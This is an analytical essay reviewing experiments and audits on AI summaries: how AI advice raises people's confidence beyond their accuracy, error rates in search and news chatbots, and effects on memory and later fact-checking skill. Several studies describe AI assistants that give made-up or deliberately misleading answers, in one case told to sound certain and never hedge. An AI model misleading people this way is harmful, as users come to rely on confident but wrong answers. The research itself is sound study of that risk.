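A good summary should make its readers more confident, because it makes them right more often. Confidence becomes a problem when it rises more than accuracy, or when it stays high on claims that the summary gets wrong. Experiments have found both problems. Confidence rose most when people had little to rely on except an AI that was nearly always wrong. When people also had the evidence, or when every group saw the AI's answer, confidence hardly changed, even if the AI misled them.

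### Three patterns

Confidence can rise together with accuracy, as it did in the *Althea* experiment while people had the tool.

Confidence can also rise while accuracy falls. For example, a reader who was 75% sure and right 75% of the time might become 90% sure but right only 60% of the time. Their confidence would then exceed their accuracy by 30 percentage points.

Confidence can also stay the same while readers catch fewer errors, as happened with readers who saw an AI explanation in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

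Calibration fails when the gap between confidence and accuracy widens, whether across all claims or only on those where the summary is wrong. A rise in confidence is not a failure in itself, but calibration can fail even when both rise, if confidence rises much more.

### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the clearest case of confidence rising while accuracy falls. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Only some had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the model's answers were usually made up. After the first experiment,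 they replaced the live model with recordings of its answers, three for each question.

*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), a news report on the research, lists results from different experiments together. In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people with AI declined 3%. In the last three experiments, among people with no money at stake, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2% right. The researchers measured confidence in only one experiment, where it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

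In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 on average and got 27.6% of the questions right, so as a group they had a realistic idea of how little they knew. People with AI rated their confidence at 75.9 on average and got 10% right. These comparisons are rough, because the scale did not ask for percentages and it is unclear what a confidence rating means after an answer of "I don't know", but neither problem could explain the 66-point gap in the AI group.

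Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess. Those without AI declined to answer only 17% of the questions in this experiment, compared with 32% to 44% in the other experiments without money at stake.

### Advice that people didn't ask for

In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to ask the AI. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared beside every question, much as a summary appears above search results. "I don't know" answers fell by a similar amount in both designs, from 32% to 2% when people had to ask and from 35% to 1% when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

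The table gives the results of the fifth experiment. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI advice displayed | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, paid for accuracy | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI advice displayed, paid for accuracy | 7% | 14% | 79% |

When people were not paid for accuracy, the advice raised the share of wrong answers by 53 percentage points. About 33 of those points came from people who would otherwise have said "I don't know", and about 20 from people who would otherwise have been right. Forcing everyone to choose an answer would have hidden most of this harm, because people without the advice would have had to guess instead of saying "I don't know".

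People seem to have copied the AI's advice almost completely. Two of its 18 recorded answers gave a color the researchers accepted as right, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 11%. The groups that had AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%.

### Paying for accuracy

In the last three experiments, the researchers offered some participants ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. Among people with AI, this raised accuracy from 10% to 17% in one experiment, from 11% to 16% in the next and from 7% to 14% in the last. People without AI still did much better, at 27% to 33%. The payments also led people with AI to say "I don't know" more often in two of the three experiments, but never for more than 8% of the questions.

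When participants had to request the advice, those paid for accuracy did so less often, for example on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. Paying for accuracy also improved it when the advice appeared automatically, so payment must have made people more willing to reject advice they had seen.

Pay hardly changed how confident people with AI were, though. Their average rating was 73.5 with pay and 75.9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. This may explain why pay did not help more. Under these rules, answering is worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure, so people who felt about 74% sure had good reason to answer. In the fifth experiment, the rules imply an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions for people who saw the AI's advice, compared with four cents for people who did not.

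### Questions built to defeat the AI

One objection is that the researchers picked questions the AI would get wrong. With ordinary questions, the same behavior would probably have made people more accurate. The chosen questions were also hard mainly for the model used in the experiment. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed to identify the vehicle in an Italian comedy but were often right on the other questions.

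Marcoccia and colleagues reply that they needed wrong advice to separate the effect of using an AI from the quality of its advice. If the AI had usually been right, people who stopped saying "I don't know" might have been delegating sensibly to a good tool. The researchers argue that using wrong advice rules out that explanation.

The reply is only partly convincing, because participants did not know the advice was bad. Someone whose usual AI tools are right three quarters of the time could reasonably feel 76% sure of an answer from one. They would be well calibrated over a year of such questions, even though they were badly wrong about these six. The experiments therefore show that people did not recognize bad answers and that having an answer was enough to make them confident, but not how often this causes mistakes in normal use. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested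 whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much with an AI that is usually right.

### An AI that is right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026) used a less extreme test in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Their participants solved seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which the researchers set up to give either the right answer or the tempting one at random, with a short justification.

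In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Each happened about half the time, so their overall accuracy was about 51%, roughly five points higher than without AI. Their confidence was almost 12 points higher, at 77.0% compared with 65.3%, so the increase in confidence was about twice the increase in accuracy. People without the chatbot were overconfident by nearly 20 points, and those with it by about 26.

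In that experiment, participants rated their confidence once, at the end. In a later one, they rated it after every puzzle and were just as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Even so, they were right more often on the answers they felt surer about. When Shaw and Nave paid for right answers and told people after each puzzle whether they had been correct, those who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers, up from 20%, but confidence did not reliably change.

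### Finding answers in videos

People in the film and puzzle experiments had no sources to check. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, however, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave 917 people videos that contained the answers. Each person answered nine questions in three rounds, on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. The videos were shorter than a minute for some people and one to five minutes long for others.

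The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group had only the videos. Another also had an AI assistant that could process the videos and usually answered correctly. The last group had the same assistant for two rounds, but in the third round the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers, and about 90% of its answers were wrong.

The table shows how accurate people were with the longer videos, depending on whether they had watched the part that contained the answer. Some of the figures are calculated from the differences that Møller and colleagues report.

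| Help available | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Videos and a helpful AI | 93% | 85% |
| Videos and a misleading AI | 81% | about 17% |

Watching the relevant part of the video seems to have prevented most of the harm from the misleading AI, although people who chose to watch may have been more careful anyway. But people with the misleading AI gave more than 60% of their answers without watching that part. Their overall accuracy works out at roughly 40%, compared with 76% for people who had only the videos.

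Confidence did not fall with accuracy. It averaged about 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions and was only slightly lower when people had not watched the relevant part of the video. Møller and colleagues found practically no difference in confidence between people with and without AI, even though those with the misleading assistant made many more mistakes.

The helpful assistant made people about 10% faster with short videos and 25% faster with long ones. When the assistant was misleading, people with long videos still finished 24% faster than those without AI, but people with short videos were 1.5% slower. Some people evidently became suspicious and checked its answers. With short videos, people asked the AI and then watched the relevant part for 15.7% of the questions when it was misleading, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. With long videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%.

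The two helpful rounds probably made the deception more effective. People who had long videos and an assistant that stayed helpful used only the AI for 37% of questions in the first round and 59% in the third. Møller and colleagues therefore caution that their results apply to a tool that misleads people after they have come to trust it, not to misleading tools in general.

### Why confidence rose in some experiments only

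The next table shows the confidence ratings on a common scale from 0 (the lowest possible rating) to 100 (the highest). The conversion is crude because people may use a five-point scale differently from a slider.

| Study | What the comparison group had | Confidence, comparison group | Confidence, AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | No AI and no sources | 30 | 76 |
| Shaw and Nave | No AI and no sources | 65 | 77 |
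| Møller and colleagues | Videos | about 88 | about 88 |
| Irons and colleagues | AI answer and full article | 78 | 80 |
| Warren and colleagues | AI verdict and two documents | 80 | 78–80 |

Confidence with AI was between 76 and 88 in every study, while in the comparison groups it ranged from 30 to 88. AI raised confidence most where people would otherwise have had little reason to be sure. People who already had a video or an article were confident without the AI, so it could not raise their confidence much.

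The choice of comparison group also matters. In the study by Warren and colleagues, where confidence did not differ between the groups, everyone saw the AI's verdict. Everyone also saw the AI's answers in the study by Irons and colleagues. If seeing the answer makes people more confident, it would have done so in every group, so comparing the groups could not reveal the effect. The two studies tested whether adding an explanation to the answer raises confidence, and found no sign that it does.

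That cannot be the whole explanation, because everyone in Kim and colleagues' experiment on links also saw the AI's answer, and adding links still raised their confidence. Without links or an explanation, though, their confidence was only 60 to 65 on the common scale, which left more room for it to rise. None of these experiments varied how much other information people had while keeping the questions the same, so the explanation fits the results but remains untested.

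The type of question may matter too, because some answers are easier to check than others. Most people don't remember what color a turtle was in an animated film and can't work it out, so they can't tell if an answer is wrong. A reasoning puzzle contains everything needed to check the chatbot's solution, and a document may contradict a verdict. Participants in the study by Warren and colleagues were slightly more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong, by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. This small difference suggests that reading the documents gave some of them a reason for doubt.

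Feedback affects whether people learn to doubt a bad tool. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer science, logic and probability questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. For some people the chatbot always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time, and the reliable one did no better, at 38%.

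Participants in both studies answered without finding out whether they were right. This helps explain why their confidence stayed high when the AI was wrong. It does not explain why confidence rose with the film questions but not with the videos, because it was true of both studies.

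## How often are the summaries wrong?

In most experiments so far, the researchers set how often the AI would be wrong, and many chose a third or half of the time to get enough errors to study. Since 2025, several teams have measured the error rates of tools that readers use outside experiments. Their figures range from under 3% to 100%, mainly because the teams counted different things.

A summary can contain a false statement. For example, a summary of the windmill claim might wrongly state that turbines never repay the energy used to build them. A summary can also make a claim that its cited source doesn't support, even if the claim is true, such as by giving the right payback time but citing a page that doesn't mention it. Or it can mislead readers with accurate sentences by leaving out a fact that changes the answer, such as by quoting the remark about badly placed windmills but omitting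 the part about good sites.

### Claims that the cited pages don't support

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, audited the summaries Google places above its search results. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States and collected 7,583 summaries. An AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split these into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the pages its summary cited. About one claim in nine (11.0%, the total of the last three rows of the table) lacked support.

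| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gave 2023) |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page described a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
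| Not mentioned on any cited page | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

Most of the 11% may therefore be true. The audit also left out the text of social media posts and videos, which many summaries cited. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some of the contradictions arose only because weather pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

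The unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the summaries. Summaries contained about 13 claims on average. If every summary had 13 and one claim in nine lacked support at random, only about 22% of summaries would be fully supported, but 42% were. Someone who relies on a whole summary still has a better than even chance of relying on at least one unsupported claim, while the chance is closer to one in nine for someone who takes a single fact from it.

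### Health questions

Health was the best topic in that audit, with support for 94.8% of claims, although this figure comes from only 74 summaries. A few months later, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support in the same Google feature. From September 16 to 18, 2026, they entered 3,611 health questions from a collection OpenAI had built to test medical chatbots, and Google produced a summary for 96.4% of them. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with a citation, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

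Much of the gap between the two audits probably comes from their methods. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the summary cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for each statement. The health questions were also longer (typically 31 words) and often more complex than most trending searches. The software that judged support in the health study was also too strict. It found support for 47.1% of the cited statements, which the researchers raised to 56.7% after comparing a sample with human judgements.

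Agnoli and colleagues also measured whether the answers were medically right. GPT-4.1 marked them using a scheme physicians had written for each question, which gave points for what a good answer should include and deducted points for particular mistakes. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Even among the lost accuracy points, 89% were for missing content and only 11% for errors in what the summaries said. The scheme suited longer answers than Google gives, so the completeness score is probably too low.

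The stated errors were sometimes serious. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On those questions, 22.2% of the summaries made at least one such claim. This rate applies only to questions for which physicians had named such a claim, so it is not an error rate for health searches in general. A general test for factual errors would have missed many of these claims, since 28% of the summaries that passed one still contained a claim physicians had said to avoid.

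Summaries with better support from their sources were no more accurate, and summaries that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest. This may be because Google's model writes much of the answer from what it learned in training and attaches sources afterwards, though Agnoli and colleagues could not test this. The measures of support and accuracy were both rough, which could hide a weak link between them, and a slight link did appear among the shorter questions. A reader who finds no support on the cited page therefore hasn't shown that the statement is false. Even a supported statement may mislead, because the page may be wrong or the summary may have left out something important.

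### News questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested chatbots on the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which 22 broadcasters in 18 countries collected in May and June 2025. Journalists at those broadcasters rated each answer. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers:

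- In 31%, the problem was sourcing. The cited source didn't support the answer, for example, or there was no source at all.
- In 20%, it was accuracy, including altered quotations.
- In 14%, it was missing context that a non-expert would need to avoid being misled.

Some answers had several problems. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants.

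Harder questions produced far more errors. Setting sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The chatbots did worst on fast-moving stories, detailed figures and topics where opinion is easily confused with fact. They declined to answer just 17 of 3,113 questions.

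The journalists may have marked strictly, because they were judging how possible competitors used their own organizations' work and the EBU was pressing regulators to act on AI assistants. They also told the chatbots to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which most people would not do. On the other hand, in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell to 37%, from 51% in an earlier BBC round with similar methods. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published another round.

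### Finding an existing fact-check

A chatbot that searches the web can fail because it finds the wrong pages or because it misjudges the right ones. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) largely removed the first problem. They tested 15 AI models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-step scale. They scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six ratings equal weight. To score well, a model has to find most of the claims with a given rating and seldom give that rating to other claims.

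Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory alone. Built-in reasoning raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find anything useful. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the few that best matched the claim. With nine summaries, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

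The low scores exaggerate how wrong the unaided models would seem to a reader, because calling a "True" claim "Mostly true" counts as a full error. Every claim in the test had its own fact-check in the database, and every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model only had to recognize the matching summary and copy the rating to score high.

The study therefore shows how much a tool gains from finding an answer that experts have already worked out. The same articles were on the open web, so the models that could search lost much of that gain because they searched poorly. The researchers conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information, not reasoning, but this is a stronger conclusion than their test supports. The software tested by Pavlíček and colleagues had no verdict to copy, and most of its errors came after it had found the right evidence. When fact-checkers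 have not yet reviewed a political claim, a chatbot faces both the problem of finding the right evidence and the problem of reasoning from it correctly. Readers can at least check whether its summary cites a fact-check of the same claim.

### Twenty summaries of a crash

The highest error rate comes from a test of video summaries. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) had AI models summarize animated clips in which a car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were each asked five times for a factual summary, of at least 300 words, of each of two nearly identical 25-second clips. All 20 summaries contained errors, between seven and 21 apiece, and 19 did not mention that the car hit anyone. On average, the summaries omitted about half of the details that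 the researchers had listed as central. Sixty percent added things that were not in the video, such as extra pedestrians.

At least nine of ChatGPT-5.5's ten summaries must have shared the omission, so it wasn't confined to the smaller model. But 20 summaries of nearly the same clip can't give a general error rate. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) reports a larger test, covering 120 clips. Evaluators judged 55% of those summaries free of factual errors and 64% complete, and rated 28% as low quality because they left out key facts or seriously misrepresented the event. These error rates are still high, though far below 19 in 20. Summaries of text may be more reliable than the video summaries in either test.

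### Remembering the summary

Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested whether a bad summary can mislead people who have already seen the evidence. American adults each watched one of two video clips. The only important difference was whether a car came to a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, participants read a summary and answered questions about the video. In some of the summaries, the researchers had swapped one sign for the other.

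Among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% of those with an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those with a wrong one. Guessing between the two options would have produced about 50%. Participants remembered the rest of the video well, answering 91.4% of 11 minor questions correctly, according to Khusainov (2026) in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, a Russian news report on the research. Telling people that an AI had written the summary did not help. Among those with a wrong summary, 46.3% of people who thought an AI had written it chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a professional transcriber had.

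The 39-point gap probably overstates the damage, because everyone read a summary. People who had forgotten the sign could learn about it from an accurate summary, so a group with no summary might have scored below 83.6%. The experiment also can't show whether the wrong summary replaced a memory or supplied a detail the reader didn't remember. In both cases, the reader reports having seen something that wasn't there, and may be sure of it.

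Having seen the evidence gives readers limited protection against errors in a summary, because they compare the summary with their memory of the evidence. Memories leave out details, and the summary fills them in when the reader needs them. SmarterArticles cites 1978 experiments by Loftus, Miller and Burns in which misleading information about an accident distorted memory more when people received it just before the memory test than just after the event. A fact-checker who reads the documents on Monday and the summary on Wednesday, then writes the verdict, is reading the summary at the more harmful time.

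Going back to the evidence works better. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, people could watch the videos while they answered. Those who watched the relevant part avoided most of the harm from a misleading assistant, even though the researchers had instructed it to sound certain and never hedge. This result is only loosely comparable with the crash experiment, because the questions and wrong answers differed. No one in the crash experiment read a summary that left out the collision, which was the error the AI models made. People may be harder to mislead about the main event than about a road sign.

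### When the rates justify a check

None of these studies tested the models that AI companies released in the last months of 2026. The September figures for health searches come closest, but they cover only Google's search summaries, not any chatbots. Newer models probably make fewer errors on the same questions, as the BBC's two rounds suggest, but how many fewer is unknown.

The table applies the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile to some of the measured rates, using each rate as the chance that the reader's verdict would be wrong. As before, it assumes that a check reveals 70% of errors and turns 5% of right verdicts into wrong ones. Both figures are invented.

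| What the researchers measured | Rate | Checking pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Search-summary claims that a cited page contradicts | 2.7% | never pays |
| Problems in news answers about World Cup hosts | 9% | 57 times the check |
| Search-summary claims without support | 11% | 31 times the check |
| News answers with a significant accuracy problem | 20% | 10 times the check |
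| Health summaries with an error physicians had named | 22% | 9 times the check |
| Problems in news answers about a trade war | 48% | 3 times the check |

The AI rater tested by Jain and colleagues gave a wrong verdict on about 12% of sentences, close to the figure in the third row. That row overstates the case for checking. Many unsupported claims are true, so a reader who marks them all false will change far more than 5% of right verdicts to wrong ones.

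At these rates, opening the sources for every simple fact isn't worth the time unless a mistake would have serious consequences. For a developing news story or a detailed medical question, a five-minute check is worthwhile if an error would waste even an hour. The best kind of check also depends on the likely error. Opening the cited page can reveal a misquotation, but the health summaries lost most of their points for missing content, which the cited page may also omit. Finding such omissions often takes an independent search.

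## What people can do once the tool is gone

Independent search is a skill, and people who always have a summary get little practice at it. Most of the mistakes described so far, such as the made-up film answers that people copied in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, happened while the AI was available. Summaries may also leave people less able to check claims alone later. People could lose ability they already had, or they could miss practice that would have improved it. Researchers have to compare people who used a tool with people who didn't to detect a loss, and with people who spent the same time checking claims without it to detect missed practice. So far there is some evidence of missed practice, but little of a loss.

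### A retest ten days later

In the *Althea* experiment, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues asked 961 American adults to judge claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. One was a rumor that the language-learning company Duolingo had apologized for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson.

One group received a summary from the researchers' tool, which is also called Althea. The summary opened with a verdict ("Supported", for the Duolingo claim), then gave the evidence and the fact-checkers' own rating. People could ask for more detail.

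Another group used the tool for guided exploration. Four buttons let people ask about the claim's source, existing fact-checks, other evidence and the arguments on each side, in any order. After each answer, the tool prompted them for their own view. One participant learned that the Duolingo claim came from social media and wrote that it might not be credible. The tool responded that there was not yet enough evidence to decide, and the participant then asked about fact-checks.

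People in the self-search group saw the claim and a link to its source, and were told to spend a few minutes checking the claim with any websites or tools they would normally use. A control group read unrelated news.

About ten days later, 601 of the participants came back and judged five new claims without the tool. Everyone except the self-search group also re-judged five claims from the first session. The researchers had not told anyone the right answers.

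| | Summary | Guided exploration | Self-search | Unrelated news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first session | 84.0% | 83.5% | 73.2% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy later, same claims | 57.5% | 58.3% | not tested | 49.3% |
| Accuracy later, new claims | 60.8% | 58.7% | 77.1% | 61.4% |
| Confidence, first session (out of 5) | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Confidence later (out of 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 4.30 | 3.85 |
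| Returned for the retest | 70.6% | 74.5% | 45.8% | 67.3% |

While people had the tool, both versions helped them far more than searching alone did. Most of that benefit was gone ten days later, even on claims they had already checked. Among people who returned, summary readers had been 27 points more accurate than news readers in the first session, but they were only eight points more accurate when they judged the same claims again and had no advantage on new claims.

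The people who had used the tool were no worse than the news readers either, so the experiment gives no sign that using it damaged their ability to check claims. They hadn't learned anything from it that they could apply elsewhere, which is not very surprising after one session that typically lasted 14 minutes.

Participants' confidence fell along with their accuracy, so losing the tool did not leave them overconfident. However, these later ratings cover only the repeated claims, and the researchers did not measure the same participants' confidence in their answers about the new claims.

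### Doubts about the self-search group

Churina and colleagues conclude that the help that most improves accuracy at the time teaches people least. That conclusion depends on the self-search group, the weakest part of the experiment. The researchers added this group after randomly assigning everyone else. Its members were similar to the other participants in age, gender, education and party, but they may have differed in unmeasured ways.

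Fewer than half of the self-searchers returned. Those who did had scored 75.8% in the first session, compared with 71.0% for those who dropped out, a difference that could be due to chance. To test how much the dropouts might matter, the researchers removed the group's best scorers until its return rate effectively matched that of each of the other groups in turn. The self-searchers' accuracy on new claims then fell to between 63% and 67%, still higher than in the other groups but no longer significantly so. For the advantage to disappear completely, the dropouts would have had to average between 43% and 48%, well below what any other group scored on those claims.

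The self-search group was also the only one tested the way it had practised. The other two checking groups had learned to work with a tool that the researchers then took away. Churina and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could make the self-searchers' scores look more stable.

The self-searchers' scores were surprisingly stable. Those who returned were right 75.8% of the time when they were free to search, and 77.1% of the time on new claims that, according to the researchers, they judged without any tool. The new claims were probably not much easier, because news readers scored about the same on them as they had in the first session. If the self-searchers really had no help, a few minutes of practice had fully made up for not being able to search. It seems more likely that they were already better judges, or that some of them looked up the new claims as they had the old ones. Looking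 claims up would be a useful habit to have gained, but it is different from being able to judge them unaided.

The self-searchers may also have used AI. Their instructions allowed any tool, and the researchers did not record which sources participants consulted. In earlier interviews for the same project, people who were asked to check a claim alone increasingly turned to chatbots.

The researchers describe the guided exploration mode as withholding the verdict, but it gave interim judgements and showed people the ratings of professional fact-checkers. For the Duolingo claim, the participant who asked about fact-checks saw that the website Snopes had rated it true. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would learn more from assistance that gave them only evidence.

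People who explored used more of the five available ways to check a claim, averaging 4.0 compared with 3.1 for summary readers. The researchers report that they kept this habit after ten days. But their measure shows only how much people's behavior changed between the sessions, not in which direction, so a large value could also mean that they had dropped the habit. Using more methods in the first session did not predict better accuracy in the second.

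### A month of talking to a chatbot

A skill is more likely to change over several weeks than in a single session. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain for four weeks. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed each one with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and judged it again. They then judged four new items alone. Half of the items were fakes made with AI.

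The chatbot searched the web for the headline, looked for flaws in the picture and tried to persuade people of the right answer. It raised their accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items straight after the chat, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week four than in the first session. Accuracy on real items hardly changed, while accuracy on fake items fell by about 26 points, calculated from the reported trend.

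The 15.3-point fall is between two scores from people who had just used the chatbot. Conner-Simons, in the MIT article *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, incorrectly describes it as a decline from before the study started. The scores from the start of each session, before any chat, are a better guide to lasting ability. They rose slightly in week two and were 6.8 points below the first session's in week four, a difference that could be due to chance.

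Rani and colleagues suggest that people recovered between sessions, and that the steeper fall came partly from tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot. The difference between the two declines is also uncertain. It is 8.5 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points if we treat the declines as independent.

The study cannot show that the chatbot caused either decline, because nobody did the same tasks for a month without it. People may have become bored or less careful by the third session. Tiredness within a session is not enough to explain the result, because people judged the new items equally late in the session in the first week. They would have had to tire faster, or care less, each time they came back. Boredom could also explain why the decline was concentrated on fakes. Someone who stops looking for flaws, whether from boredom or because they expect a chatbot to do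 it, will miss fakes and still accept real pictures. The sample was also small and selective, because 28 of the 105 people recruited dropped out and the researchers excluded ten more for failing attention checks.

The study is more convincing as evidence that people did not learn. The chatbot talked them out of 81% of their wrong first judgements and gave reasons each time. Yet the margin of error on their scores before each chat allows for an improvement of less than two points over the month, though boredom could have hidden a larger one. People may not have learned because the chatbot's success depended heavily on searching the web, which someone looking only at a headline and a picture could not do. In a small pilot, the chatbot's accuracy fell from 100% to about 43% without search, even though it could still examine the pictures.

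Trusting this chatbot was also reasonable, because the researchers had removed the six items it got wrong. Over the month, the share of messages in which people agreed with it rose from 21% to 29%.

Eighteen of the 67 participants started out sceptical but came to believe that the AI was teaching them. Conner-Simons reports that these people felt they were getting better as their performance declined. But the decline is an average for the whole group, so some of the 18 may have improved. The researchers also sorted participants by attitude only roughly, and they quote the same answers from one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

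### The same facts as links or as a summary

Searching may teach people about a subject as well as how to check claims about it. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants to test whether people learn less from AI summaries than from web links.

Hedrih (2026) describes the main experiments in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject from either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the advice. In a later experiment, people used either ordinary Google results or Google's AI summaries to prepare advice on a healthier lifestyle.

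People who learned from AI spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and less original. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the subject. They found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

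One explanation is that the AI gave people fewer or less varied facts. To rule this out, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people identical information. Each person typed one query and received prepared results, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The same pattern appeared, so the summary's form must have contributed to the effect.

People with links had to combine the information themselves, but they generally spent more time learning than people with summaries, so either difference could explain the result. The written advice is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because someone who knows just as much may write less if they care less about the task. Hedrih notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice.

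Melumad reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that, in one experiment, adding web links to ChatGPT's answers did not motivate people to explore the original sources once they had the summary. Link-opening rates were also low in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

Participants who read summaries reported learning less than those who read webpages. This doesn't fit well with the argument that summaries stop people searching by making them feel informed. These participants seem to have stopped searching even though they knew their understanding was shallow, perhaps because it was good enough for the task.

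An AI summary may also be good enough for checking a single claim. Melumad recommends AI for quick factual answers but advises against relying on summaries alone for a deeper understanding. A person checking one rumor about turbines needs only the answer, while a journalist who covers energy for years needs enough background to notice when a claim, or a summary of it, looks wrong.

### Remembering what you work out yourself

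Churina and colleagues explain their results with two ideas from the psychology of learning. One is desirable difficulty, the finding that some ways of making practice harder reduce performance at the time but improve later memory. Examples include spacing practice out and having learners recall an answer instead of rereading it. The other is the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better if they produce it themselves. For example, someone who has to complete the pair "hot – c___" is more likely to remember "cold" than someone who reads both words.

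On this account, a self-searcher produces the answer by finding the turbine documents, comparing them and reaching a verdict, while a summary reader only receives it. It also fits the experiments by Melumad and Yun, in which people with links had to put the facts together themselves. And it predicts the *Althea* results, where self-searchers did worse than tool users at first but better later.

The generation effect is not an exact match for this result, because it concerns memory for the particular answers that people produced. It most directly predicts that self-searchers would remember their verdicts on the original claims better than summary readers would. The experiment did not test this, because the self-search group judged only new claims at the follow-up. To do better on new claims, people must have learned a method, which is a bigger step than remembering an answer.

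The theory does offer a plausible reason why guided exploration taught people no more than the summary. Both groups rated their task as about equally demanding, so the guided version may not have made people work any harder. But difficulty helps only if people persist, and in the interviews, many people who tried to check a claim alone gave up within five minutes. The self-searchers' follow-up session was also the least popular, with an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, while every other batch of sessions averaged at least 4.4.

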